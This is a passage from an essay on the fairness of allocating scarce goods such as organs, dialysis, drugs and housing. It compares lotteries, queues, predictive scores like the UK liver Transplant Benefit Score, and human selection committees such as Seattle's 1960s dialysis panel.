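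In another of his examples, a rescuer can save only one of two people. The rescuer might toss a coin or save the person whose name is already on a slip of paper. If you think the name is as likely to be yours as the other person's, your prospects of survival are the same either way, so you have no reason to pay for a coin toss. You would have a reason to pay if the chance the toss gave you were a good in its own right.

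Piller replies that Broome never needed chances to be goods. On his reading, a lottery for a kidney partly satisfies the requirement to treat equal claims equally, even though the loser receives no part of the kidney. The allocator treats the claimants equally by giving them the same chance, but unequally by giving only one of them the kidney.

I think this saves the argument but weakens it, because its value now depends entirely on how the allocator behaved, and there may be other ways to be impartial.

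Henning suggests saving whoever has the next birthday, or simply picking someone, as you might pick a stranger in a crowded street to ask the time.

Defenders of lotteries answer that an allocator who simply picks may be influenced by racism or sexism without knowing it, and a lottery prevents this. Henning replies that a prejudiced allocator will already have misjudged who has an equal claim, so the wrong people will be in the draw. He is right that a lottery can't correct earlier prejudice, but it removes one opportunity for prejudice and lets the allocator show the loser how the final choice was made.

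### Taurek and the numbers

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), Taurek argues for tossing a coin to decide between saving one person and saving five. In his example, one man, David, needs the whole supply of a life-saving drug, while five other people need only a fifth each. Most people would save the five, but Taurek argues that each person would lose only their own life, and nobody would suffer the loss of five lives.

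*Don't Count on Taurek* argues that his view leads to inconsistent choices. To see how this might happen, suppose Taurek is indifferent between saving David and saving the five, and also between saving David and saving only four of the five. He then seems committed to indifference between saving all five and leaving one of them to die for no reason. He could reply that having no reason to prefer either option doesn't make them equally good, but he would then need to explain how the fifth person counts when the choice is between saving five and saving four, but not when the alternative is saving David.

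An allocator can take numbers into account without always treating the larger group. Lawlor, in *Taurek, Numbers and Probabilities*, rejects the choice between always saving more people and always tossing a coin. Broome's theory also allows positions between these two. On his theory, fairness does not add claims together, so saving the five is unfair to David, but satisfying more claims does more good, which may outweigh the unfairness. An allocator could also give each of the six people one ticket and treat the winner's whole group. David would then have one chance in six, and the draw would save 4.3 people on average, compared with three for a coin toss and five for always treating the larger group.

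### When a model predicts who has the stronger claim

Broome would hold lotteries even if we knew how strong every claim was. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, add that a learned system only estimates the strength of claims. The system may lack relevant facts about a person, or its training data may contain few people like them. Developers can also train several models that are equally accurate overall but disagree about particular people. Someone may then lose a place only because the institution happened to use one model rather than another.

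Their remedy is to train many models on different samples of the data. Anyone whom all the models rank high enough gets a place. A lottery allocates the remaining places among people whom only some models rank high enough, and a person's chance depends on how many do.

They tested this on Swiss unemployment records from 2003. They assumed that job programmes had places for a quarter of the people, and that these should go to those who would otherwise be out of work for at least a year. Of the people who had received no help, 44% stayed unemployed that long, and picking the highest-ranked quarter was right only about 63% of the time. With one type of model, the method allocated 32% of the places by lottery, and accuracy fell only from 64.3% to 64.1%. With a less stable type, it allocated 74% by lottery, and accuracy fell from 62.9% to 61.5%.

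One objection is that uncertainty alone gives no reason to draw lots. If B will probably gain the most, giving B the organ still has the best expected result, however unsure the forecast. Jain and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks it fairer to give people a chance can count that fairness as one of an allocation's benefits. They also argue that the benefit lost by drawing lots may not be real, since it can be smaller than the error in the predictions. In their Swiss results, accuracy fell slightly with every type of model they tried, which supports a more modest conclusion. But a year without work is only a rough measure of who has the strongest claim to help.

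They accept Hooker's point about very unequal claims, and give the example of two patients whose chances of survival are 99% and 1%. For such cases they propose a partial lottery, which gives places outright to the strongest candidates, excludes the weakest and draws lots among those near the cut-off. With one organ and four patients, the allocator might draw only between B and D. B would have a 62.5% chance and D 37.5%, and the average gain would rise from 17.6 years to 21.25. But A would have no chance, although A's claim is not far below D's, so Broome's complaint about slight differences would still apply to the choice of who enters the draw.

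### The same people refused everywhere

Their other argument is about many institutions using the same model. They cite a report that over 60% of Fortune 100 companies use the same supplier of automated hiring tools. Suppose four employers each interview a quarter of the same applicants. If they all use one ranking, 75% of the applicants get no interviews. If each employer holds a separate lottery with equal odds, only about 32% get none. The number of interviews is the same, but fewer people get all four.

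Jain and colleagues tested this in simulations by measuring the proportion of people whom every institution rejects. In one simulation, a partial lottery made each institution's choices about 2% less useful to it, but reduced that proportion by more than 20% when there were more than two institutions. They also expect lotteries to help when one success makes another more likely. For example, a patient who had good medical care early in life may have a better prognosis later, and so be chosen for care again.

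This argument fits job interviews better than organs. A second interview is usually worth less to an applicant than the first, so it makes sense to spread interviews across applicants, but a patient needs only one heart. Patients are repeatedly excluded from transplants when they rank below new arrivals each time an organ becomes available. A lottery would give them another chance with each organ, but it would sometimes pass over a patient who would gain more.

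### What a queue measures

A queue ranks people by when they joined it. First-come, first-served would be rather like a lottery if people fell ill at random and joined immediately, but people join sooner if they hear about the resource early, have a doctor who refers them promptly or can travel easily. *Transparency, health equity, and strategies in state-based protocols for remdesivir allocation* reports that during the Covid-19 pandemic, some US states distributed the drug remdesivir to hospitals on request or first-come, first-served, with Vermont taking requests by fax. Such a system can favor hospitals that submit their paperwork fastest.

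Queues have advantages. A person in a queue usually moves forward, while someone can lose a lottery again and again. Waiting can also be a burden in itself, as it is for a patient on dialysis, and this might strengthen the person's claim. But a place in a queue doesn't depend on how long someone can safely wait. Patient C will die in about ten weeks, so joining the list last would leave C with little hope.

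*Lottery or Triage?* cites Emanuel and colleagues' advice that hospitals choose at random, not by order of arrival, among Covid-19 patients with similar prognoses. A lottery suits these patients because their claims are nearly equal and the order in which they fell ill has little bearing on what they are owed.

Where people live can affect their chances much as their place in a queue does. Alós-Ferrer, García-Segarra and Ginés-Vilar (2022), in *Ethical allocation of scarce vaccine doses*, criticise the European Union for dividing Covid-19 vaccines among countries by population before each country applied its own priorities. In their example, two territories share 60 doses. Territory A gets 40, vaccinates all 17 of its highest-priority people and has 23 doses left for the next group. Territory B gets 20 doses for 23 highest-priority people, so three of them go without. They propose allocating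 doses to priority groups across all territories first, then dividing each group's doses among the territories in proportion to the group's size there. They prove that no other rule both respects the order of priority everywhere and gives people in the same group equal chances wherever they live.

### A real weighted lottery

In December 2021 the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center, a system of 35 hospitals, learned it would receive 450 doses of an antibody drug to protect people with weak immune systems from Covid-19. More than 200,000 of its patients might have qualified. McCreary, Essien and colleagues (2023), in *Weighted Lottery to Equitably Allocate Scarce Supply of COVID-19 Monoclonal Antibody*, describe how a group of clinicians and community representatives designed a lottery in two weeks. The group rejected first-come, first-served and referral by doctors because it thought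 these would deny many people a real opportunity to get the drug and worsen existing inequalities.

The group limited the draw to the 10,834 patients with the weakest immune systems, whom staff found by searching medical records. Each patient got one entry, except the 1,800 who lived in the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, who got two. A patient had about a 3.6% chance with one entry and 7% with two. The designers had two reasons for the extra entry. People in these neighbourhoods were more likely to catch the virus, so protecting them would benefit the whole community. They were also more likely to belong to groups that had died at disproportionately high rates during the pandemic, so the extra entry might narrow the gap in death rates. In Broome's terms, a benefit to the community does not strengthen a person's claim, but that person's own greater danger might.

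The weighting worked as planned in the draw. People from disadvantaged neighbourhoods won 131 of the 450 doses, compared with about 75 in simulations of an unweighted lottery. State guidelines did not allow the system to consider race directly, but Black patients won 41 doses, compared with 32 in the simulations.

Much of this advantage disappeared after the lottery. Only 125 of the 450 winners received the drug, because many declined it, could not be reached by phone or turned out to be ineligible. Three of the 41 Black winners received it, compared with 118 of the 402 white winners. The lottery did not equalise patients' trust in the drug or how easily they could get to a clinic.

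New doses arrived about every two weeks, and everyone in the group eventually got an offer. So losing usually meant a delay, which is much easier to accept than not getting the only organ that could save your life.

### Who draws the lots

In Pittsburgh, people chose who could enter and how many entries each person got, and an online random number generator picked the winners. The staff who ran the draw did not know the patients' identities, and two of them watched to make sure it followed the rules. The lottery would have been just as fair if a committee had drawn names from a hat with the same chances, but a loser may find a program harder to check than a hat. Henning describes a coin that everyone believes is fair until scientists find that it was heavily biased. Many people would say the loser of the toss has grounds for complaint, even though nobody meant any harm.

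Human decisions already vary without a lottery. Jain and colleagues note that judges disagree with one another about the same case and with their own past decisions about similar ones. They do not accept this inconsistency as a substitute for a lottery, because it does not give people chances that match their claims and often works against marginalised groups. Still, a person whom one committee refuses may succeed with another. If the committees all adopt the same software, that second chance disappears unless someone deliberately adds randomness.

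Health services rarely use lotteries. *Lottery or Triage?* gives Oregon's draw for places in Medicaid, the public health insurance programme, as an unusual example. Public hostility may be one reason they are rare. *The Equality of Lotteries* (Saunders, 2008), which defends lotteries between children with equal claims, reports an outcry when Brighton and Hove in England began to allocate school places by lottery. Parents expect a reason when they lose a place, and a lottery doesn't provide one.

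Committees may also find lotteries hard to reconcile with their purpose, since their members are there to weigh evidence. Broome replies that an expert who understood fairness would sometimes draw lots. But a committee that agrees with Hooker that the stronger claim should always win will almost never do so, because if it talks for long enough it will find some difference between any two patients. Scores that a computer calculates to several decimal places will show a difference immediately.

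## How does a principle become a score?

People have to make four choices before a computer can calculate a score, though its decimal places can make it look like a measurement. They choose what the model predicts (the prediction target), how far ahead it predicts (the time horizon), which facts about each candidate go into the calculation (the inputs), and a cut-off, which determines who can join the ranking and how far down it the supply will reach. Statisticians and doctors usually make these choices, often for practical reasons such as what the records contain, but each choice can change which patient receives an organ.

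The UK had to make all four for its National Liver Offering Scheme, which began in March 2018.

### Choosing what to predict

Before 2018, a liver went to a transplant centre in the donor's region, which chose a patient according to need. Doctors could estimate need with the UK End-stage Liver Disease score (UKELD), a fairly simple formula based on the blood levels of a few markers. In November 2013 a working group began to look for a better system. NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs the scheme, gives the group's instructions in its policy *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025). The group had to recommend the system that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined the list.

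The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes three goals that the NHS considered. Ranking by need puts the sickest first, and ranking by "utility" puts first whoever will live longest after a transplant. Ranking by benefit combines the two:

score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival without a transplant

Each half of the subtraction needs its own model. Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* how statisticians fitted one model to past patients' survival on the waiting list and another to survival after a transplant. Using records that had not been used to fit either model, they then simulated who would have received each liver if patients were ranked by the first model alone, the second alone, or the difference between them. They counted deaths on the waiting list and years of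 life under each ranking, and judged the difference the best basis for offering livers. The NHS adopted it as the Transplant Benefit Score.

"Best" here means best on the measures the statisticians used. Nobody had told the working group to minimise deaths among people under 40, or to ensure that no one waited for five years. Waiting time plays no part in most patients' scores because, the Trust says, research found that it does not help to meet the same goals of need, utility or benefit. That may well be true, but people usually defend queues because a queue avoids comparing people, not because it saves more lives.

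The score covers only some livers. About half of all livers come from donors whose hearts have stopped, and these go to the nearest transplant centre, where doctors choose the recipient. Children and people with sudden liver failure are among those given priority on separate lists. Of the remaining livers, the scheme randomly selects 10% for patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, and ranks those patients mainly by how long they have waited. By September 2025 it had selected 491 of 4,910 livers this way, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*.

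### The five-year window

The two models count survival only over the first five years, which limits the score to about 1,826 days. The designers chose five years because they had no data for longer periods. In 2015, three years before the scheme started, a patient group objected that the five-year limit would underestimate what younger patients gain, since a young person who dies loses more years of life.

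To apply a window to the four invented patients, the allocator counts each patient's years with and without the organ only up to the limit, then subtracts the years without it from the years with it.

| Window | A (24) | B (40) | C (58) | D (50) | Who gets the organ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 1 | 3 | 4.8 | 4 | C |
| 10 years | 6 | 8 | 6 | 9 | D |
| 20 years | 10 | 18 | 6 | 15 | B |
| Whole life | 10 | 25 | 6 | 15 | B |

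The medical forecasts are the same in every row. Counting only the first five years moves the organ from B, who would gain the most years, to C, who would gain the fewest. Any window between 7 and 17 years would give it to D.

C comes first under the five-year window because all four patients would live at least five years with the organ. Each patient's gain is then five years minus the years they would live without it, so ranking by gain produces the same order as treating the sickest first.

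Something similar happened with real patients when the NHS chose to allocate livers by benefit rather than need. The five-year window turned the score mostly into a measure of need. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues explain in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that about 85% of liver recipients survive for five years, so expected survival within the window is about 4.5 years for most groups and the second model hardly affects the ranking.

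A longer window would make the forecast less reliable, because predicting 20 years of survival means relying on people who had transplants long ago, when treatment was different, or extending a trend beyond the data. The designers had to choose between a fairly reliable forecast of five years and a rough forecast of the whole benefit. The statistical concern is reasonable, but the right choice depends on how much the later years matter, which statistics cannot settle.

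### Age and the other inputs

Researchers examined the effect of age using records of 2,093 people with chronic liver disease who attended the transplant unit in Edinburgh between 2002 and 2023. Of these, 1,808 had complete records and were ill enough to qualify for the UK waiting list. The researchers combined the records with synthetic data and calculated what the scheme would predict.

| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 and over |
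|---|---|---|
| Severity of disease (UKELD) | 56 | 56 |
| Predicted survival without a transplant | 861 days | 263 days |
| Predicted survival after a transplant | 1,573 days | 1,599 days |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

The older patients scored nearly twice as high, although their disease was no more severe by UKELD or by two measures that other countries use. Nearly all of the gap comes from the first model, because the two age groups' predicted survival differs by 598 days without a transplant but by only 26 days with one.

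Age also changed the effect of the cut-offs. Patients normally need a UKELD of at least 49 to join the list. Some older patients could reach a benefit score likely to bring an offer even with a UKELD below 49, but many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, had told the Financial Times that people under 45 could never score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh results support the weaker claim that many of them had to become much sicker first.

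Whether this is unfair depends partly on whether the predictions are accurate. If people over 60 die much sooner than younger people with the same blood results, they need the liver more urgently, and a need-based rule that used age would favour them too. There is some evidence for this, because death rates became equal across age groups after the scheme sent more livers to older patients. But the Edinburgh researchers warned that short follow-up and biased waiting-list data may have made the predictions inaccurate.

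The first model wrongly predicted that a patient with liver cancer would live longer without a transplant than an otherwise identical patient without cancer. The designers had fitted separate equations for the two groups using different sources of data, and Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the data may have been younger or healthier in other ways. In the first three years, people with cancer rarely received livers under the score. The mistake was hard to find because no single number in the equations looked wrong. Researchers found it only when they simulated a whole population of patients.

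Statisticians re-estimated the equations in October 2022. In May 2023, after discussions between doctors, they set the weight for being in hospital to zero for patients without cancer, even though it had been statistically significant.

The score uses 28 facts about the donor and the patient, and the NHS publicised the list. Narayanan and colleagues think this encouraged people to look for unfairness in the wrong place, because what a score predicts often matters more than its inputs. If an allocator deletes age, other inputs may still carry much the same information.

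Practical failures can also change the ranking. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Compliance with Sequential Data Collection Submission* describes how the score is only as current as the test results that transplant centres send in. In September 2019, an untested change accompanying new kidney and pancreas schemes altered the number of liver patients who appeared in the rankings, and it took eight days to remove.

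### Did the score save lives?

In its first two years, the scheme appeared to do what its designers wanted. Allen and colleagues report that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly, patients survived longer after joining the list, and survival after a transplant did not get worse.

Later figures are less impressive. Before the scheme, 10–11% of adults who joined the list died or became too ill for a transplant within a year. Since 2018 that figure has ranged from 6% to 12%, depending on the year. The two-year figure was 12–14% before the scheme and has been 9–14% since. The pandemic makes the comparison harder, because the NHS suspended offers to named patients from March to July 2020 and some centres later closed temporarily.

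The early improvement can't all be credited to the score, either, because the NHS moved from regional to national allocation at the same time. That change let livers reach very sick patients in regions that had previously had too few. These figures also don't resolve the complaint about age, because a scheme can reduce deaths on the waiting list while giving up many years of life that its patients would have had after the fifth year.

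### The 2025 review

Narayanan and colleagues call the scheme an example of "sleepwalking into utilitarian ethics". They argue that automation favours utilitarian aims because these are easy to calculate, while no committee wants to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking. Their point about drinking is reasonable, but the priority view is also easy to calculate, since it needs only a function such as −1/x. The UK designers lacked a public decision about which calculation to use.

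They suggest three ways to reduce the age bias: collect better data, adjust the algorithm so that the ages of recipients match what society considers right, or stop using age. They dislike the last option but concede it may be the easiest to defend to the public.

NHS Blood and Transplant reviewed the scheme in 2025. In April, seven patient organisations asked it to give more weight to years gained after the fifth, to reconsider the weighting of age, and to count a patient's quality of life on the waiting list as part of need. Their joint response, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), quotes a patient who had a transplant at 27 and who, after a couple of years of waiting, had planned how to end their life. Counting quality of life this way would have the opposite effect from QALYs, because a poor quality of life would raise a patient's priority.

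By September the review committee had a draft. Its main recommendations appear in PSC Support's *NLOS*, the response of a charity for people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, a liver disease that doctors typically diagnose in people's twenties or thirties. The committee proposed:

- a score based on need, which would add quality of life and other clinical factors to UKELD
- no use of age as an "unadjusted" variable
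- extra points for people with certain diagnoses
- a calculator that would let people work out priority scores
- an appeals process, to begin immediately

A need-based score ranks C first among the four patients, as the five-year window does, so the draft would not put B first. Scoring by need would mainly help younger patients whom the current score ranks below older people with equally severe disease. Counting later years, as the charities request, would help young people for a different reason: they have more to gain. A 35-year-old with moderate disease might rank high if the NHS counted a whole lifetime but low if it counted only need.

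If the first model is right that age is a cause of early death, a score that leaves it out will underestimate the urgency of older patients, and more of them may die waiting. The word "unadjusted" allows a compromise, but someone would have to choose the adjustment. Quality of life raises a similar problem, because the committee acknowledged that no validated tool exists to measure it for this purpose.

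Until a new scheme is in place, PSC Support wants transplant centres to keep choosing who receives the livers that are not allocated by the national score. It says doctors have used this freedom to help patients whom the score disadvantages. It also complains that some changes to the scheme had still not been made more than five years after officials agreed to them.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* reported in November 2025 that statisticians were examining the likely effects of the recommendations. A month later, Manas (2025) announced in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the committee had completed its review and that Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford would lead the implementation. Rowe had co-written the Edinburgh study, and Mumford heads the organisation's transplant statistics. The allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still used the Transplant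 Benefit Score.

### Stand-ins for need

Choosing the wrong target can do harm even when the forecast is accurate. Narayanan and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Ziad Obermeyer and others of an algorithm that US health systems used to select patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's treatment would cost and used that as a stand-in for how ill they were. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so Black patients had to be sicker to receive the same score.

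Suppose two patients are equally ill. One sees several specialists and will cost $7,000 next year, while the other cannot get time off work for appointments and will cost $4,000. A perfect forecast of costs ranks the first patient higher. Developers could not correct this by making the model more accurate, because it predicts cost instead of illness.

The US kidney system had a similar problem with an input. Doctors use a blood test to estimate how well a patient's kidneys work, and the estimate helps determine when the patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant. For years, many doctors used a formula that gave Black patients a higher estimate than other patients with the same test result. This made their kidneys appear healthier, so some started waiting later than they should have. Because the allocation rule favored patients with more waiting time, it passed on this disadvantage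 even though it didn't mention race.

In 2023 the national transplant network required kidney programmes to restore the lost time. In March, HealthDay (2026) reported on a study of the results by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which covered 181,314 candidates. Between January 2023 and June 2025, 21,119 people had time restored, a median of 1.7 years each and 51,061 years in total. The change was associated with 5.3 more transplants per 1,000 listings among Black candidates and no significant change among other candidates.

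The increase came when the policy began. Transplant rates then declined slowly, at the same pace in both groups. The researchers compared trends before and after the policy, so other changes in 2023 could account for some of the increase. Restoring waiting time also came too late for patients who had died or become too ill for surgery before 2023. But because the rule was based on waiting time, officials could calculate how much each patient had lost and restore it.

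### Forecasting urgency for hearts

Grace Lyden and colleagues have also proposed a new score for US heart transplant candidates. The current system sorts candidates into six levels of urgency, and doctors can ask for an exception when they think a patient belongs in a different one. The researchers used the records of adults who were candidates between January 2019 and August 2025 to build the score from five laboratory results and the use of four support devices.

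HealthDay (2026) reported in October that the new score had an average accuracy of 0.807, compared with 0.693 for the six levels. Roughly, if one candidate will soon die without a transplant and another will not, the score ranks the first as more urgent about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

The researchers then re-ranked the candidates for 45,530 donor hearts. Two-thirds of the people who had received a heart would have been lower on the list. The new ranking would offer hearts first to people in greater danger. The first person on the list would have a 15.7% risk of dying within six weeks without a transplant, compared with 11.2% under the old ranking. William Parker, one of the researchers, said the new policy could save more lives.

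Offering more hearts to people close to death saves lives only if enough of them survive the transplant, and an urgency score doesn't predict that. Because four of the nine inputs are devices, doctors might also be able to raise a patient's score by choosing more intensive treatment. The score predicts urgency better than the current levels do, but ranking patients by urgency needs a separate justification.

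### Highest risk or greatest gain?

Allocators outside medicine also often help the people at highest risk first. *Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources*, by Sharma and Wilder (2025), gives humanitarian aid, homelessness services and early-warning systems in schools as examples. An agency can use records from before its programme began to predict who will do badly without help. To predict who will gain most, it also has to know how the help changes outcomes for different kinds of people, ideally from a randomised trial.

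Ranking by risk would work well if the people at highest risk also gained the most. Sharma and Wilder examined this with data from five trials, which tested large grants for very poor families in India, job training in the United States, smaller classes in Tennessee schools, acupuncture for headaches, and liquorice solution for sore throats after surgery. In most of them, people at higher risk seemed to gain more on average, but the estimates were very uncertain, and the job-training trial showed no such trend. People at the same level of risk also appeared to benefit by very different amounts.

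Sharma and Wilder then compared the two ways of choosing whom to help, using only facts an agency would know in advance. Ranking people by predicted gain clearly beat ranking them by risk in only one trial, the one on smaller classes. The other trials had too few people, or too little information about them, for a model to learn who would gain.

The results changed when they gave the model part of the outcomes in advance, to imitate a much better forecast. Ranking by gain then produced significantly more total benefit in all five trials. It usually still did when they biased the data by removing up to 40% of the treated people, starting with those with the largest estimated gains, and the same share of the untreated people, starting with those with the smallest. They also gave extra weight to people at high risk, as a prioritarian would. Where ranking by gain worked at all, ranking by risk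 typically did better only if an allocator counted someone three-quarters of the way up the risk scale at least 4.5 times as much as someone a quarter of the way up.

No agency can see outcomes in advance, so this is an estimate of what better data might achieve. With ordinary data, even a utilitarian might sensibly help those at highest risk, because allocating by a reliable forecast of risk may do more good than allocating by an unreliable forecast of gain. The British Liver Trust similarly points out that doctors can predict who will die without a liver transplant better than they can predict how long someone will live after one.

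There may also be a reason to help people at high risk that doesn't depend on how much they would gain. If need gives a person a claim, in Broome's sense, that person is owed help even when someone else would gain more. Sharma and Wilder acknowledge that their comparison assumes only outcomes matter, and that someone who rejects this assumption might prefer to rank by vulnerability.

### When there is very little to give

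The last choice is how far down the ranking the help should go, and the budget often determines this. *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) compares two ways of dividing a small supply. Strict ranking helps everyone in the first category before anyone in the second, while weighted allocation gives each category a fixed share of the supply.

They measure the gap between two social groups' chances of receiving help in two ways, as a difference and as a ratio. Suppose 40% of one group and 1% of the other receive help. The difference is 39 percentage points, and the ratio is 40. If a slightly larger budget adds one percentage point to each group's share, the difference stays at 39 points, but the ratio falls to about 20. Under strict ranking, the ratio can therefore be very large when one group receives almost nothing, and small changes in the budget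 can alter it sharply.

Their real example is milder. It uses data from October 2024 on people in the shelters of a large North American city and assumes that families receive permanent housing before single adults. If there were homes for only 5% of the people, 5.5% of refugees and 4.4% of everyone else would get one. An official might consider this difference of about one percentage point negligible, but refugees would be 26% more likely to get a home, and Moon and Guha think that people waiting for one would notice this. The rule doesn't take refugee status into account, but refugees do better under it because a larger share of them are in families.

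The effect is less strange than the word "paradox" suggests. As long as the homes run out before every family has one, the ratio depends only on the proportion of each group in a family. Cutting the budget further would leave the ratio at 26% but shrink the difference towards zero. Strict ranking produces its largest relative gap when homes are scarcest, though the gap then affects the fewest people.

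Weighted allocation reduces the gap. When Moon and Guha reserved 70% of the homes for families and 30% for single adults, the refugees' advantage fell from 26% to 13%. However, about 140 of the 468 homes would then go to single adults instead of people in families, even if families really are more vulnerable.

The UK liver scheme already reserves a share in this way. People with variant syndromes would score badly on a forecast of survival, because itching is rarely fatal, and they might wait indefinitely without their 10% share. The size of that share determines how much relief from suffering counts against survival, and it can't be derived from a survival model.

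## How do human committees and caseworkers decide?

Researchers found faults in the UK liver score by running its equations on real and simulated patients. Committees are harder to test because their members usually decide a case once, may not know exactly why they voted as they did, and rarely learn what another panel would have chosen. People can therefore easily end up comparing a machine's documented errors with an idealised picture of human judgment. The evidence about real committees and caseworkers is patchy but sufficient to correct that picture.

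### The Seattle dialysis committee

In 1960 Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, devised a tube that stayed in a patient's arm, so doctors could repeatedly connect the patient to a dialysis machine. Chronic kidney failure was no longer fatal for anyone who could get a machine, but very few people could. Sanford reports in *What Scribner Wrought*, a history of dialysis and the law, that the Seattle centre opened in January 1962 with three machines, enough for about nine patients.

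Doctors screened the candidates first. They accepted only people with no complicating illness, and they advised rejecting children and everyone over 45. A committee of seven then chose among the rest. Alexander (1962), whose article in Life magazine made the committee famous, lists its members as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labour leader and a surgeon. The county medical society appointed them, and they served anonymously and without pay. The doctors gave the committee no criteria, and one doctor later admitted, "We really dumped it on them." The members knew the patients only by number.

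At their first meeting the members seriously discussed drawing straws, and the surgeon was almost ready to vote for it. Instead they listed factors to weigh, including age, sex, marriage, dependents, income, wealth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential". They also decided to consider only residents of Washington State, because state taxes had helped pay for the research. That rule excluded their first candidate, a doctor's wife from a neighbouring state.

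Alexander reconstructed one meeting from the members' memories. The committee had two places for five candidates, none of whom could survive without one until another centre opened. The banker began with a housewife from Walla Walla, whose husband could not afford to move the family to Seattle. The housewife on the committee pointed out that a chemist and an accountant had the best education. The surgeon took it as a sign of character that a small businessman was active in his church. The labour leader argued that a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. After an hour and a half, they chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

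The committee had never settled what it was trying to achieve. The chemist's education counted in his favour if the aim was to save the people who would contribute most to society, but his savings counted against him if the aim was to spare society the cost of supporting widows and orphans. Alexander concluded that a candidate had a better chance if he had many children, had no money and fell ill when few others were competing. A statistician would have had to decide on an aim in order to choose a prediction target, but the seven committee members could switch between aims as they talked without noticing.

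Sanford describes an influential 1967 attack on the committee by David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier, who accused it of measuring people by middle-class suburban values and wrote that "the Pacific Northwest is no place for a Henry David Thoreau with bad kidneys". They accepted that doctors might need wide discretion while dialysis was experimental, but thought that afterwards almost any impersonal criterion would be better than comparing people's social worth case by case. The Los Angeles Times (1991) wrote that being a wife, a person of colour or unmarried had not helped a patient. The committee's members would not tell Alexander how many patients they had considered, and such secrecy makes this kind of bias difficult to measure.

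Christopher Blagg, who later directed the centre, defended the committee by arguing that somebody had to choose. In University of Washington Magazine's *UW dialysis innovation remains a life-saving loophole*, he estimated that it considered 80 medically suitable people between 1962 and 1967 and accepted 60. If he is right, the committee turned away far fewer people than its reputation suggests, because most were excluded before their cases reached it. Doctors thought only about one in 50 people dying of kidney disease was suitable for treatment. The centre also expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. The town of Shelton raised $30,000 for a young milkman through pancake breakfasts and bake sales. A war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want his neighbours' charity.

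By 1971 state funds, private insurance and donations could pay for every suitable patient referred to the Seattle centre, so the committee stopped selecting patients. Rettig (1991), in *Origins of the Medicare Kidney Disease Entitlement*, traces how Congress then passed a last-minute amendment that gave more than 90% of Americans public insurance for chronic kidney failure. President Nixon signed it on 30 October 1972. Eggers (2000), in *Medicare's end stage renal disease program*, reports that the programme had treated over a million people by 2000.

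Doctors then began to accept children, old people and patients with other serious diseases for dialysis. In the 1960s an expert committee had predicted fewer than 40 new dialysis patients a year for every million people, but by 2010 there were about 400. Treatment had improved and the population had aged, so the prediction was not simply a disguised form of rationing. Still, doctors seem to have considered some patients medically unsuitable only while machines were scarce.

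Few ethicists now want a committee to judge social worth, though some have tried to preserve the idea. In *What if some patients are more “important” than others?*, Lavazza and Garasic (2022) suggest letting patients volunteer to give up intensive care for someone a special committee has judged "important". They concede that such judgments lack clear criteria and are open to bias.

### Selection committees and appeal panels

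Transplant teams still meet to decide who joins a waiting list, and they still consider whether a patient will keep up with treatment, as Seattle's labour leader did when he looked for will power. In *Does Race Influence Decision Making for Advanced Heart Failure Therapies?* (2019), Breathett and colleagues gave 422 heart-failure professionals a description of a patient who was a black man in some copies and a white man in others. On rating scales, the professionals recommended treatment about equally for both. But 44 of them also talked through the case in interviews, where they worried more about whether the black man would follow instructions. They tended to offer the white man a transplant and the black man a mechanical pump. There were few interviews, but they resemble a selection meeting much more closely than the rating scales do.

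Institutions can also give a committee reasons to choose badly. According to the American Society of Nephrology, more than 90% of patients and transplanted kidneys already survive the first year at most US transplant programmes. A small fall in that figure can damage a programme's standing, so some programmes turn down organs that might have helped their patients. Their doctors may judge the risk of surgery quite accurately but give too little weight to the risk of continuing to wait, because regulators measure only deaths after a transplant.

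Boards that grant exceptions have a narrower job. They decide requests from doctors for patients whom the usual formula or criteria fit badly. In the United States, regional boards used to decide these requests for liver patients and refused them at different rates. A single national board has since replaced them and decides faster.

Since 2011, the UK's National Appeals Panel for livers has considered people who do not meet the normal criteria for joining the waiting list. Each of the seven transplant centres has one vote but cannot vote on its own patient, and an appeal normally needs four votes. The panel considers whether the patient has a better than even chance of living five years after a transplant, whether the risk of dying within a year without one exceeds 9%, and whether a transplant would relieve a very poor quality of life. Patients who win their appeals still have to wait for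 a liver under the usual rules.

Between 2011 and 2020 the panel received 149 appeals. It approved 128 and declined 19, and doctors withdrew two. It approved all ten appeals for children. Among adults, it approved 52 of the 56 most urgent requests and 66 of the other 83. Twelve of the 19 people it declined had cancer, usually of a kind likely to return.

Of the 118 adults the panel approved, 95 received a transplant. Of these, 98% survived for a year and 90% for five years, compared with about 95% and 83% for ordinary patients having a first planned transplant. The panel clearly did not waste livers on hopeless cases, but these results don't show how the people it refused would have done, and some of them might also have done well. The results also don't show whether the panel was consistent. Testing that would require giving the same case to two separate panels. The high approval rate may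 mean that centres sent only strong cases, or that doctors were generous to colleagues whose votes they would need later.

### What caseworkers do without a formula

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for public employees, such as police officers and social workers, who deal directly with people and have freedom in how they apply policy. They have too little time and information, and their agencies often give them conflicting goals. Lipsky argued that they cope by developing simple routines for most cases and saving their attention for the difficult ones.

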